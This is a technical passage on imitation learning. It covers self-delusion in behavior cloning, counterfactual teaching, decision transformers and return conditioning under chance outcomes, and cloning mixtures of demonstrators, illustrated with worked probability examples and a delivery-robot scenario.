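For de Haan and colleagues, the right causes are the causes of the demonstrator's actions. Goal pursuit also depends on the effects of the robot's own actions. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to brake because of pedestrians, just as the courier does, and a mechanic then swaps the brake and accelerator pedals. The robot still presses the pedal the courier used to brake, and it speeds up, so it fails the changed-dynamics test even though it relies on the right cause.

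The address on the docket is one of the causes of the courier's turns, so a robot that relies on the right causes has to use it, though perhaps only by following a simple rule that fails in a dead end. The right causes can also include things that have nothing to do with delivery. If the smell of coffee makes the courier stop at a café, an accurate clone that can detect the smell will stop there too.

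Following the wrong cue doesn't rule out goal pursuit either. If every customer in the recordings had a red door, the robot might head for red doors instead of the address on the docket. It might also find its way around obstacles to reach one, as some reward-trained agents do when they have learned the wrong target. An engineer who sees the robot arrive at the wrong house should block its route and check whether it finds another way to the same red door.

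## Self-delusion, or taking one's own actions as evidence

The light on the dashboard misleads a cloned driver because the driver's own braking turns it on. A policy can also treat its own actions directly as evidence about the world, if the demonstrator knew something that the recordings leave out. Researchers call this error self-delusion. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes human drivers who know the weather forecast and slow down for ice that they can't see. In recordings of these drivers, high speed is good evidence that there is no ice. A cloned car without the forecast might happen to set off fast, take its own speed as a sign that there is no ice, and keep driving fast.

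### The prize-or-frog problem

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

A model trained on these records learns that the expert opens each box half of the time and always finds the prize. If it sees the expert open box 1, it can work out where the prize is:

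P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

This is correct as a prediction about the expert. But suppose the model plays the game itself, without knowing where the prize is. It samples from its prediction of the expert's choice, which amounts to tossing a coin, and picks box 1. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it applies the same formula and predicts the prize with certainty. It would have been equally certain had it picked box 2, so P(prize | a) = 1 for either action a, although the model will find a frog half of the time.

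The correct calculation uses the do-operator, which marks an action as set from outside. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the coin toss did not, so the choice of box carries no information about the prize. The chance of a prize is then an average over the two arrangements:

P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

The model can still learn from what happens next. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, the prize must be in box 2. Ortega and colleagues' general rule is that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

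The records alone can't establish that this is the right calculation, because they would look the same if a magician always moved the prize to whichever box the player was about to open. In that case, choosing box 1 would guarantee the prize. To calculate the effect of an action, the model needs information about what caused what, as well as which events occurred together.

### Repeated choices

In a game with one round, the delusion makes the model overconfident but is harmless, because the model had no better choice. It becomes harmful when the model has to act again. Ortega and colleagues show this with five slot machines, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time.

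Let θ be the best machine, a the machine played and o the result. The model can update its estimate of θ in two ways, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the term P(a | θ), the chance that an expert who knew θ would have played this machine. Suppose the model plays machine 3 first and it doesn't pay. Under conditioning, the weight for machine 3 being the best is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the weight for each of the others is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that machine 3 is the best is therefore 0.15 / (0.15 + 4 × 0.075), or 0.33. It was 0.20 before the pull, so losing has made the model more confident in machine 3. The same calculation gives the rest of the table:

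| Result of playing machine 3 | Probability that it is the best, conditioning | Probability that it is the best, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| It pays | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| It doesn't pay | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| It fails five times in a row | 0.89 | 0.001 |

Acting on P(next action | do(past actions), observations) amounts to Thompson sampling, a method for learning by trial and error. Before each pull, the agent randomly picks a machine, choosing each with the probability it currently assigns to that machine being the best, and then does what the expert would do if the chosen machine were the best. Machines that keep failing come up less often, and under broad conditions the agent's behavior converges to the expert's. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, this method found the best machine every time, while conditioning on past actions as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs.

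Trained networks make the same error. Vuorio and colleagues cloned this expert with a network that could remember the whole episode. The network's choices closely followed the conditioning formula, and it did much worse than the expert when it played on its own.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied how long the error can last in a similar game with five options. They varied how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong. In some settings, the conditioning learner chose an option at random and kept repeating it, and after 2,000 steps it was still right only one time in five, the same as chance. An intervening learner matched the expert in every setting where the feedback carried any information.

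Self-delusion can look like the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats its previous action. But here the data leave out the cause of the expert's actions, whereas in the brake-light example they include the obstacle. Without that cause, conditioning is the best possible way to predict the expert, so larger networks and more recordings only bring a clone closer to the conditioning formula.

### When the delusion disappears, and how Gato's prompts help

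Self-delusion can occur only if a fact hidden from the model influenced the demonstrator's actions. If the model observes everything relevant that the demonstrator saw, its own action adds no information, so conditioning on that action gives the same result as treating it as an intervention. For example, a model that can observe where the prize is doesn't need to infer the location from its choice of box.

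The delusion also fades if feedback is strong enough. In the slot-machine game, the expert plays the best machine six times as often as any other, so each time the model plays machine 3, it multiplies its odds that machine 3 is the best, against each other machine, by 6. A failure divides these odds by only 3. If the best machine paid 95% of the time and the others 5%, a failure would divide them by 19, so the model would soon try another machine.

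For the same reason, a less reliable expert can be easier to copy. Swamy and colleagues found that conditioning worked in a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes, since each action then seemed to reveal less about the right answer. A slight difference in the expert's error rate or the quality of the feedback could also determine whether the clone ever recovered.

Reed and colleagues, who developed Gato, knew about the problem, and several of them had worked on it with Ortega. They write that sampling actions "can condition the model to solve the wrong task" when several tasks look alike. For example, a simulated arm's first movements might resemble those of another task, and Gato might then continue with that task. The demonstration prompts reduce this risk because they reveal the task before Gato acts.

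A prompt is a limited remedy because it can reveal only what the demonstration shares with the present episode. A recording of an expert winning an earlier round of prize-or-frog would show that the aim is to find the prize, but not where the prize is now. Gato's context window is also so short that on the real robot its own actions soon replace the prompt, except for whatever its run-time memory retains. In preliminary experiments, different kinds of prompt gave very similar performance, so it is unclear how much self-delusion the prompts prevented.

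### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a different way of training, which they call counterfactual teaching. It requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and is available during training. At each step, the learner predicts the expert's action, then samples an action of its own and carries it out. The expert reveals what it would have done in the learner's place, and the learner's loss is:

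−log P(expert's action | learner's past actions and observations)

The past actions in this formula are the learner's, rather than the expert's as in ordinary cloning, and they depend on the hidden fact only through what the learner has observed. Suppose the learner opens a box at random. It then picks box 1 equally often whether the prize is in box 1 or box 2, so its choice doesn't help predict what the expert would do next. Training therefore removes the false inference. If the learner finds a frog, the expert's next label is the other box, and the network learns to respond to this result.

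The procedure is much like DAgger's but has a different purpose. DAgger is meant to prevent errors in unfamiliar states, and its advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. When the expert knows a fact hidden from the learner, the learner needs the expert's labels even if it predicts the expert's recorded behavior perfectly.

Ordinary recordings can't simply replace the expert. Suppose a recording shows a courier turning right toward the clinic, but the robot turns left. The recording doesn't show what happens after a left turn, or what this courier would have done next. An engineer could switch to a recording that begins with a left turn, but that courier may have been going to the bakery instead of the clinic. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem would remain even if the dataset contained every possible route.

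Vuorio and colleagues do without expert labels by letting the learner practice in the environment. They train one network to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds to the learner's actions. They then apply this network to the expert's recordings and train a policy to copy the expert given the inferred fact. They also prove that recordings alone can be enough, but only if the hidden fact stays the same throughout each episode and the expert provides infinitely many, infinitely long demonstrations that keep returning to every combination of state and action.

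A developer may be able to check in advance whether a hidden fact will interfere with imitation. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a criterion that determines from a causal diagram whether imitation is feasible. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes an approach to the whole problem that takes fewer resources, which is to learn most of the task from recordings and then remove the delusion with a shorter period of online training.

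### Hidden facts in control tasks

Vuorio and colleagues tested their method on three simulated control tasks. In one, the policy must land a spacecraft, and the expert knows which of two commands fires the left engine and which fires the right, but the learner doesn't. In the other two, the hidden facts are a robot's target speed and the location it should run to, respectively. On all three tasks, an ordinary clone with a memory did much worse than a clone that received the hidden facts as input. Their method matched DAgger on two tasks and came close on the third.

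The spacecraft task resembles a changed-dynamics test, since the same command can have opposite effects in different episodes. To copy well on this task, a policy would have to work out from the spacecraft's motion which effect a command had in that episode. The result shows that training on recorded behavior can contribute to adaptive control, provided the learner also gets to practice. However, the training covered both effects, so the result doesn't show what the policy would do if a command had a new one.

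Swamy and colleagues tested an ordinary clone in two simulated running tasks with a hidden target speed. Its performance fell when they gave it the last five steps as input, even though the past contains evidence about the target speed. The same history caused no sharp decline for DAgger. According to their theory, the history contains both useful feedback and the learner's own misleading actions, and the learner can learn to separate them only by training on its own behavior.

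Their guarantee for such training applies only if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the learner can recover from its early mistakes. A delivery robot that has to find out whether a bridge is open by driving onto it may be unable to recover if the bridge is closed.

### Tests on language models

Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to language models, which learn from text whose writers knew things they didn't state. After a model generates a sentence, it reads it as if such a person had written it. Their example is an imagined fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it has tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again.

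Later experiments found related behavior. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The team rewrote the model's earlier answers to include a chosen share of errors, and scored each new answer only on whether the model had updated the previous total correctly. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100, even those with more than 200 billion parameters.

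A history full of mistakes is evidence of a careless author, and a model that continues it by imitating that author will make more mistakes. This would be a form of self-delusion in which the hidden fact is how careful the author is. But the experiment doesn't show a model drawing a false conclusion about the world from its own action, because the model had all the information it needed to do the sum.

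Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their developers had trained them with reinforcement learning, which may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Their earlier reasoning was also removed from the history, which may have helped them treat each turn separately. Sinha and colleagues do not separate these explanations.

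Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a game closer to the slot machines. They showed the models a record of button presses and rewards in which one of ten buttons appeared up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it tended to stick with the best button it had tried and leave others untested. Reinforcement learning reduced the smaller model's preference for the frequent button from 70% to 35% when the record contained up to ten repetitions, but the preference remained high when there were many more.

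Self-delusion would explain the smaller model's behavior, but so would a simple tendency to repeat common words. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), three newer models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model) rarely rechecked the worse of two options once they had found a clear winner. That is weak evidence of self-delusion, because rechecking would have gained them little. A more direct test would have a model pick a box at random and estimate its chance of finding the prize, then compare that estimate with the one it gives after a coin toss picks the same box.

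### Copying an expert who never needs to look

Removing the delusion gives a clone accurate beliefs, but it doesn't make the clone seek information. Suppose a player of prize-or-frog can peek into a box before choosing. The prize gives a reward of 1, the frog −1 and a peek −0.1. A player who doesn't know where the prize is earns 0 on average by opening a box at random, and 0.9 by peeking first. The expert earns 1 by opening the right box at once, so it never peeks.

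The clone won't peek either. Its action probabilities are an average of what the expert would do in each arrangement:

P(peek) = 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 0 = 0

Treating past actions as interventions changes the weights in this average, but the expert's chance of peeking is zero in both arrangements, so the average is still zero. Counterfactual teaching doesn't help either, because the informed expert always names a box. Thompson sampling learns from what its actions reveal, but it doesn't choose actions to gain information. Vuorio and colleagues likewise note that their corrected policy may not identify the hidden fact as fast as possible, because doing so may require active exploration.

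*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls the resulting difference between a teacher and its copy the imitation gap. The gap also appears in practical problems. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), one expert schedules patients using information about who will arrive later, and it almost never turns away the most urgent ones. A policy that copies this expert lacks that information, so it can't reproduce the expert's results however well it learns.

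The gap closes if the demonstrator also has to search. *IGDrivSim* (2024) describes a simulated task in which the learner can see the goal only from nearby. A clone of an expert that always saw the goal never learned to explore, while a clone of an expert with the same limited view quickly learned the best policy. Schmied and colleagues found something similar with the buttons when they fine-tuned a language model on 32,000 episodes from an algorithm that searches for the best button by deliberately trying uncertain ones. The model's results were comparable to the algorithm's. Cloning can therefore reproduce a search strategy if the recordings contain one.

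A related loss can occur when language models learn from better-informed teachers. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) studies models that learn to match a version of themselves that is given extra information, such as the solution to a problem. The more information the teacher had, the less uncertainty the student expressed, and the student's results in mathematics got worse. The same kind of training has improved results in science and tool use, possibly because the test problems there were closer to the training problems.

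*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested the role of expressed doubt by fine-tuning a model on 800 of its own correct solutions, written under an instruction not to express any doubt. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the drop is about two correct answers, but it fits the idea that a model trained to copy confident reasoning can lose the habit of checking its work.

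An informed teacher can still help if it comments on the student's own attempts. Its critique can tell the student to look something up, even though the teacher would never need to. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) uses an expert model with access to reference solutions to critique a student agent's actions, including any required checks it skipped. When the researchers removed the expert's extra information, the students' success fell by 7.5% on average.

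An agent that pursued the prize would peek whenever peeking was worthwhile, even if no one had shown it how. The clone fails to do this even when it correctly assigns each box a probability of one half, so accurate beliefs are not enough for goal pursuit. If a clone does search, it may only be copying a demonstrator who had to search. Reward gives an agent a direct incentive to gather information, but the agent may not fully learn to do so. After reinforcement learning, Schmied and colleagues' model still tried only about half of the available buttons, and an extra reward for pressing untried ones raised this to 70%.

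## Decision transformers and why asking for a high return can fail

An agent that learns by reinforcement usually has to act and fail many times before it does well. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, tried to get the benefits of reward from recordings alone. They trained a network to predict recorded actions, as in behavior cloning, but also gave it the return that had followed each action. After training, the user asks the network for a high return, a method called return conditioning.

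### How a decision transformer works

Before training, a program labels each step of each recording with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. A recording becomes a sequence of returns-to-go R, observations s and actions a, and a transformer learns to predict the actions:

Sequence: R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …, where Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

Loss: −Σ log π(aₜ | R₁, s₁, a₁, …, Rₜ, sₜ)

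This is the cloning loss with one extra input. To run the network, the user enters a target return in place of R₁. The network outputs an action, the program subtracts the resulting reward from the target, and the network outputs its next action based on the remaining target.

In the courier's recordings, the nine High Street trips each returned 4 and the single canal trip returned 7. A decision transformer asked for 7 takes the canal path every time, because the only trip that returned 7 went that way, while a clone takes it once in ten trips. Each minute on the road gives a reward of −1, and subtracting that from the target raises the target by 1. After three minutes the target is 10, which equals the reward for the handover.

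Return conditioning can therefore produce better behavior than the average recording. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room to get a reward at a door two rooms later. After training on 1,000 episodes of random actions, the decision transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 3.1% for random play and 1.4% for an ordinary clone.

A clone of only the successful episodes did nearly as well, at 69.9%. Gato's developers used the same kind of filter, and it has remained competitive. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) cloned the best 10% of episodes in nine datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running robots, with all of the reward moved to the end of each episode. The filtered clone beat the decision transformer on seven of the nine and averaged 78.2 against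 75.4, with about half the parameters and a third of the training time. They suggest that when all of the reward comes at the end, the return does little more than mark which episodes are good.

Filtering works less well when data are scarce. When Chen and colleagues used only 1% of the available recordings of the Atari game Pong, a model trained to copy only the top-scoring tenth of that data scored 2.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100. The decision transformer scored 106.1, probably because it could also learn from the weaker episodes.

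The transformer itself seems to matter less than conditioning on the return. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, matched much more complex methods with a simple two-layer network, although they had to tune its size carefully and it did relatively poorly on random data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that return conditioning is the important ingredient. However, the user must choose a target return, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this can add considerably to the tuning when the right value is unknown.

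### Asking for 1 and getting −0.17

In most of these benchmarks, the same actions nearly always lead to the same result. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed what can go wrong when results also depend on luck. In their gambling task, an agent chooses one of three actions. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, as it would if it lost 6 the other half. The other gamble never pays exactly 1. The recordings come from an agent that chose each action a third of the time.

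The best possible return is 1 on average, so a user might reasonably ask for 1. By Bayes' rule, the model then picks the first gamble with probability:

P(gamble | return 1) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

The model gambles a third of the time and takes the safe action otherwise, so its average return is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17. Training on more recordings would only bring its gambling rate closer to exactly one third. Reinforcement learning would train the agent to take the safe action every time.

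The result also depends on how often the earlier agent chose each action in the recordings. If that agent had chosen this gamble 90% of the time and the safe action 10%, the model would gamble in 82% of episodes and average −1.86.

The delivery robot can fail in the same way. Suppose the canal path floods on nine days out of ten, and a flooded trip returns −10. A robot asked for a return of 7 still takes the canal path every time, because no other route has returned 7. Its average return is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.3, while the High Street would have given it 4.

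In both cases, the calculation excludes the losing episodes because they had a different return. In the remaining episodes, the gamble always wins and the canal path is always dry. The error resembles self-delusion, but here the model treats the requested return as evidence about its luck. Treating its actions as interventions would not help, because no hidden factor influenced the recorded choices.

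Paster and colleagues prove a general rule. They assume that the model has learned the recorded probabilities exactly, takes in the whole history and receives a target that occurs in the data. It then achieves the target reliably if and only if, for every step:

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, target met)

The history includes the latest action. The equation means that knowing that the target was met gives no information about the environment's luck. The gamble violates it, because a gamble wins with probability 1/2 overall but with probability 1 in episodes that returned 1. In an environment without luck, the equation always holds.

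### Asking for an average return

The same team's remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into clusters and replaces each episode's return with its cluster's average, which luck doesn't affect. One network assigns the clusters, and a second uses them to help predict the environment's next state. Training rewards the first network for clusters that reveal the agent's actions, but penalizes it for clusters that improve the second network's predictions. In the gambling task, a winning gamble and a losing one should therefore end up in the same cluster.

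ESPER then computes the average return of each cluster and trains a policy on these averages instead of the original returns. The gamble is now labeled −2.5 whether it won or lost. Only the safe action is labeled 1, so a model asked for a return of 1 takes the safe action.

The team compared ESPER with a decision transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which uses recordings to estimate how much return each action leads to. They also used two harder games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games come from a player that always drops its pieces there and hopes for the best. In 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random, the agent has to build a tile worth 128. The highest possible average is 1 in each task:

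| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The decision transformer's Connect Four result is uncertain, because Paster and colleagues also write that return conditioning could not exceed 0.2 in this game, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. ESPER did better whichever figure is used. As the theory predicts, the decision transformer did no better in 2048 when trained on all five million frames than when trained on 5% of them.

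ESPER has to learn to predict the environment, so it may fail where prediction is difficult. The two networks also train against each other, which makes the results sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

Other players are a common source of luck. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return may only mean that the opponent was weak. An earlier method labeled the recordings with the return the agent could expect against the worst-case opponent, but those labels are accurate only if the game itself has no randomness.

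### When asking for a high return works

A return-conditioned model predicts what agents did when things went well. This amounts to choosing what makes things go well only under certain conditions. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, identify three. The environment must be nearly deterministic, the recordings must include enough episodes with the target return, and the target must fall by exactly the reward received at each step. For a model that has learned the recorded probabilities exactly, they prove:

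target − average return achieved ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

Here H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result. At least a fraction α of the recorded episodes from any starting state have the target return. With H = 10, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of 10. If only one episode in a hundred has the target return, the bound rises to 10.2, which is more than the maximum return and so guarantees nothing. If every step has its usual result (ε = 0), the model reaches any target that occurs in the recordings, but the user still has to know which target is the best achievable.

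Sometimes no target gives good behavior. In one of their examples, a good action succeeds 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time, but the recorded agent took the good action only once in a hundred tries. The two kinds of success are then equally common:

P(good action | success) = (0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 1/2

A model asked for success succeeds half of the time, compared with 2% for the recorded agent and the 99% it could achieve by always taking the good action. Asking for failure, the only other target, would give a worse result.

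Even when outcomes don't depend on luck, the method may need an enormous amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task in which the better first action stands out only in episodes with very high returns. These episodes are so rare that finding one in a task of H steps takes on the order of 10^(H/2) recordings, or about ten billion for 20 steps.

### Combining parts of different recordings

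Suppose a company has recordings of couriers from two depots. Half of the trips from the north depot reached a bridge, but those couriers always turned the wrong way there, and no trip from that depot ended in a delivery. Couriers from the south depot reached the same bridge, turned the right way and earned a return of 1. A robot starting at the north depot could succeed by following a north courier's route to the bridge and a south courier's route from there, which researchers call stitching.

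Dynamic programming, the basis of methods such as CQL, can find this route by working backward. The southern trips show that the bridge is worth 1, so an action that leads from the north depot to the bridge is also worth 1. Return conditioning instead uses the return of each whole trip. No trip from the north depot returned 1, so the network has no examples to follow if the user asks for 1 there. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching the central limitation of decision transformers.

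Brandfonbrener and colleagues built two similar tasks in a simulator to see whether a network would stitch anyway by generalizing. In the easier one, following the recorded behavior led to a place where other recordings showed the way to the goal. Emmons and colleagues' simple network did almost as well as dynamic programming on this task. The decision transformer failed completely because its longer memory included where the trip had started, and no recorded trip from there had reached the goal. In the harder task, most recordings from the starting area went the wrong way, and the simple network failed too.

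Performance also depends on what the user asks for. Emmons and colleagues gave the network a location instead of a return, which let it do well on maze tasks that seem to require stitching. To do this, they had to know that the reward depended on reaching that location.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, propose choosing a new target at every step, the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state. At the north depot the target is 0, so the robot goes to the bridge half the time, as the couriers did. At the bridge the target is 1, so the robot turns the right way. Its chance of success rises from zero to one half. They also describe a version that looks several steps ahead, and prove that with enough steps it can find the best policy the recordings support.

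However, choosing the highest recorded return does not solve the problem of luck. In the gambling task, that return could be a jackpot the agent can't count on winning.

### Why imitating success can still lower the average return

The failures above may suggest that asking for success can make an agent worse than the recordings. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this can't happen if success is a yes-or-no outcome and the model copies the actions from successful episodes exactly. In each state, switching to these actions for one step raises the chance of success by a relative amount equal to:

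variance of the success rates of the actions / (average success rate)²

The variance and the average both weight each action by how often the recorded agent took it. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the formula gives 0.0001. The success rate rises only from 50% to 50.005%, because the model still chooses the two actions almost equally often. Always choosing the better action would give 50.5%.

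Russo's result is consistent with the gambling example. If a return of exactly 1 counts as success, the recorded agent succeeded half the time, and the model asked for 1 succeeds 5/6 of the time. Its average return is still negative because a loss of 6 counts as no worse than any other failure.

To avoid lowering the average return, Russo suggests scaling all returns to between 0 and 1 and marking each episode as a success with probability equal to its scaled return. An episode with a scaled return of 0.9 would have a 90% chance of counting as a success. A model that copies these successes exactly can't have a lower average return than the recorded agent.

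A more common method is to count every return above some threshold as a success. Russo illustrates the risk with 100 slot machines. One reliably pays about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. With a fairly high threshold, this method picks out the reliable machine and beats the scaled version. If the threshold is too high, only the volatile machines pass it, and the average return falls.

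### Learning from its own games

Another problem is that the recorded agents may play badly later in an episode. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* illustrates this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses.

If the recorded players choose at random, those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they have to choose two more diamonds by chance. A model asked to win therefore starts with a diamond with probability:

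P(diamond | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

Once it has started with a diamond, however, the same model always plays two more, because no other moves would win. Starting with a diamond would therefore guarantee a win, but the model usually starts with a heart, as if a random player were going to finish the game. The paper calls this predictor-policy incoherence. Overall, the model wins two-thirds of its games.

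The proposed remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins and retrain it on them. The model now finishes every diamond opening correctly, so diamond openings win twice as often as heart openings. Each round of retraining therefore doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1 to 2:1 and so on. The paper proves that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions and every action starts with a nonzero probability. Retraining would also fix the gambling model, reducing its chance of gambling from 1/3 to 1/5 and then 1/9.

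The team tested this by training a small transformer on all 255,168 possible tic-tac-toe games, then asking it to win against random opponents. After two rounds of retraining, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A measure of its incoherence did not fall steadily, though the theory predicts a steady fall only in the limit.

Retraining also reduced self-delusion in a game about opening a padlock with 15 switches, five of which had random settings that only the recorded experts knew. The original model was too confident that its guesses had opened the lock. Retraining reduced a measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18, but the model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

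Retraining lets the results of the model's own actions affect its policy, as in reinforcement learning. Russo shows that if the model collects new episodes after every small update, each update has the same direction as in REINFORCE. The model also has to act and sometimes fail, which return conditioning was meant to avoid. Russo warns that progress could stall because nothing forces the model to try neglected actions.

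### Changing the target and changing the payoff

Chen and colleagues varied the target return given to a decision transformer and found that the return it achieved rose and fell with the target in every task they tested. In the Atari game Seaquest, high targets sometimes produced better play than any recorded episode. With low targets, the same network played worse than it could. The target therefore describes the kind of episode to reproduce, which need not be one with a high return.

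For the changed-payoff test, suppose the customer moves and the company now awards the 10 points at the new door. The old recordings associate high returns with the old door, so a robot asked for a return of 7 would probably still go there. When the 10 points don't come, the target keeps rising by 1 a minute and soon passes 10, the highest return-to-go in the recordings. The network then has to extrapolate, and nothing in its training favors trying another door.

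## Copying many demonstrators with different goals

A target return selects which kind of episode an agent imitates from a mixed set of recordings. Most behavior-cloned agents have no such input, and they are often trained on recordings of many people with different goals, as VPT was.

### A street with two destinations

Suppose a robot's depot is halfway along a street, with a bakery ten blocks to the left and a clinic ten blocks to the right. Half of the couriers turn left for the bakery and half turn right for the clinic, and none of them ever turns back. The robot carries parcels for both. A clone that has learned the recorded frequencies exactly averages over demonstrators, just as the best predictor of a courier's next step averaged over destinations:

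π(a | h) = Σ P(k | h) πₖ(a | s)

Here πₖ(a | s) is the probability that demonstrator k takes action a in the current state s, and P(k | h) is the probability that the history h came from demonstrator k. At the depot each group of couriers has a weight of 0.5, so the robot turns left half the time.

The robot's next moves depend on whether the network receives its history as input. If it does, one move to the left raises the weight of the bakery couriers to 1, because no courier bound for the clinic went left. The robot then continues left and reaches the bakery after ten moves. On the next trip the history is empty again, so the robot may go to the clinic.

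Now suppose the network's only input is its current block on a map. Couriers from other depots also use the street, so half of the recorded moves in every block go each way. The weights stay at 0.5, and the robot is equally likely to go either way at each block. It needs 100 moves on average to reach an end of the street, because the average length of such a random walk, in moves, is the square of the distance in blocks. Each move matches one that couriers made, but no courier drove back and forth like this.

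The network with memory makes the same inference that causes self-delusion, but here the inference helps by keeping the robot on course. If the only parcel on board were for the clinic, the network would send the robot to the wrong door half the time.

Someone who watched one trip might conclude that the robot's goal was to reach the bakery, but over 100 trips, it would go there about 50 times. The clone is consistent within an episode but has no single goal across episodes.

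### Averaging and selecting

Averaging can cause worse errors when a network outputs a single number instead of a probability for each action. Suppose a tree stands in the road, and half of the couriers steer 30 degrees to the left of it and half 30 degrees to the right. A network trained to minimize its squared error learns the mean, 0.5 × (−30) + 0.5 × 30 = 0, and drives into the tree. Gato's design avoids this problem because a network that gives each steering bin its own probability can assign high probabilities to both sides and almost none to the middle.

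Developers can also change the weights in the mixture. If they label each recording with its demonstrator, a user can enter a label to give that demonstrator a weight of 1. A decision transformer's target return is such a label, although it identifies a result instead of a person. A prompt changes the weights through the history, as the first move to the left did. Filtering the data changes them too, so discarding half of the clinic trips raises the bakery's share from 1/2 to 2/3. All of these methods select which behavior the network copies without requiring it to compare outcomes.

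Selecting among demonstrators can also improve performance. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) argue that chess networks trained on many players blur their styles and suppress rare but effective moves. They fine-tuned copies of existing chess networks, including Karvonen's, each on the games of one of ten grandmasters. They then combined the five strongest copies and trained a small component to choose among them as the position changes. Against Stockfish, the combination did better than either the individual copies or networks trained on pooled games. It can switch between grandmasters during a game, so its strength doesn't depend on sticking to one demonstrator.

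### Outplaying the demonstrators

A network trained to imitate many weak chess players can play better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks to predict moves in Lichess games, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The 1000 and 1300 networks reached ratings of around 1500, but only when the researchers lowered the sampling temperature.

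Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most probable outputs. At temperature 1, the model samples from the probabilities it has learned. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal clone can't beat its best demonstrator this way if all k demonstrators have equal weight in every situation. Its average reward R is then just the average of theirs:

R(clone) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the largest Rᵢ

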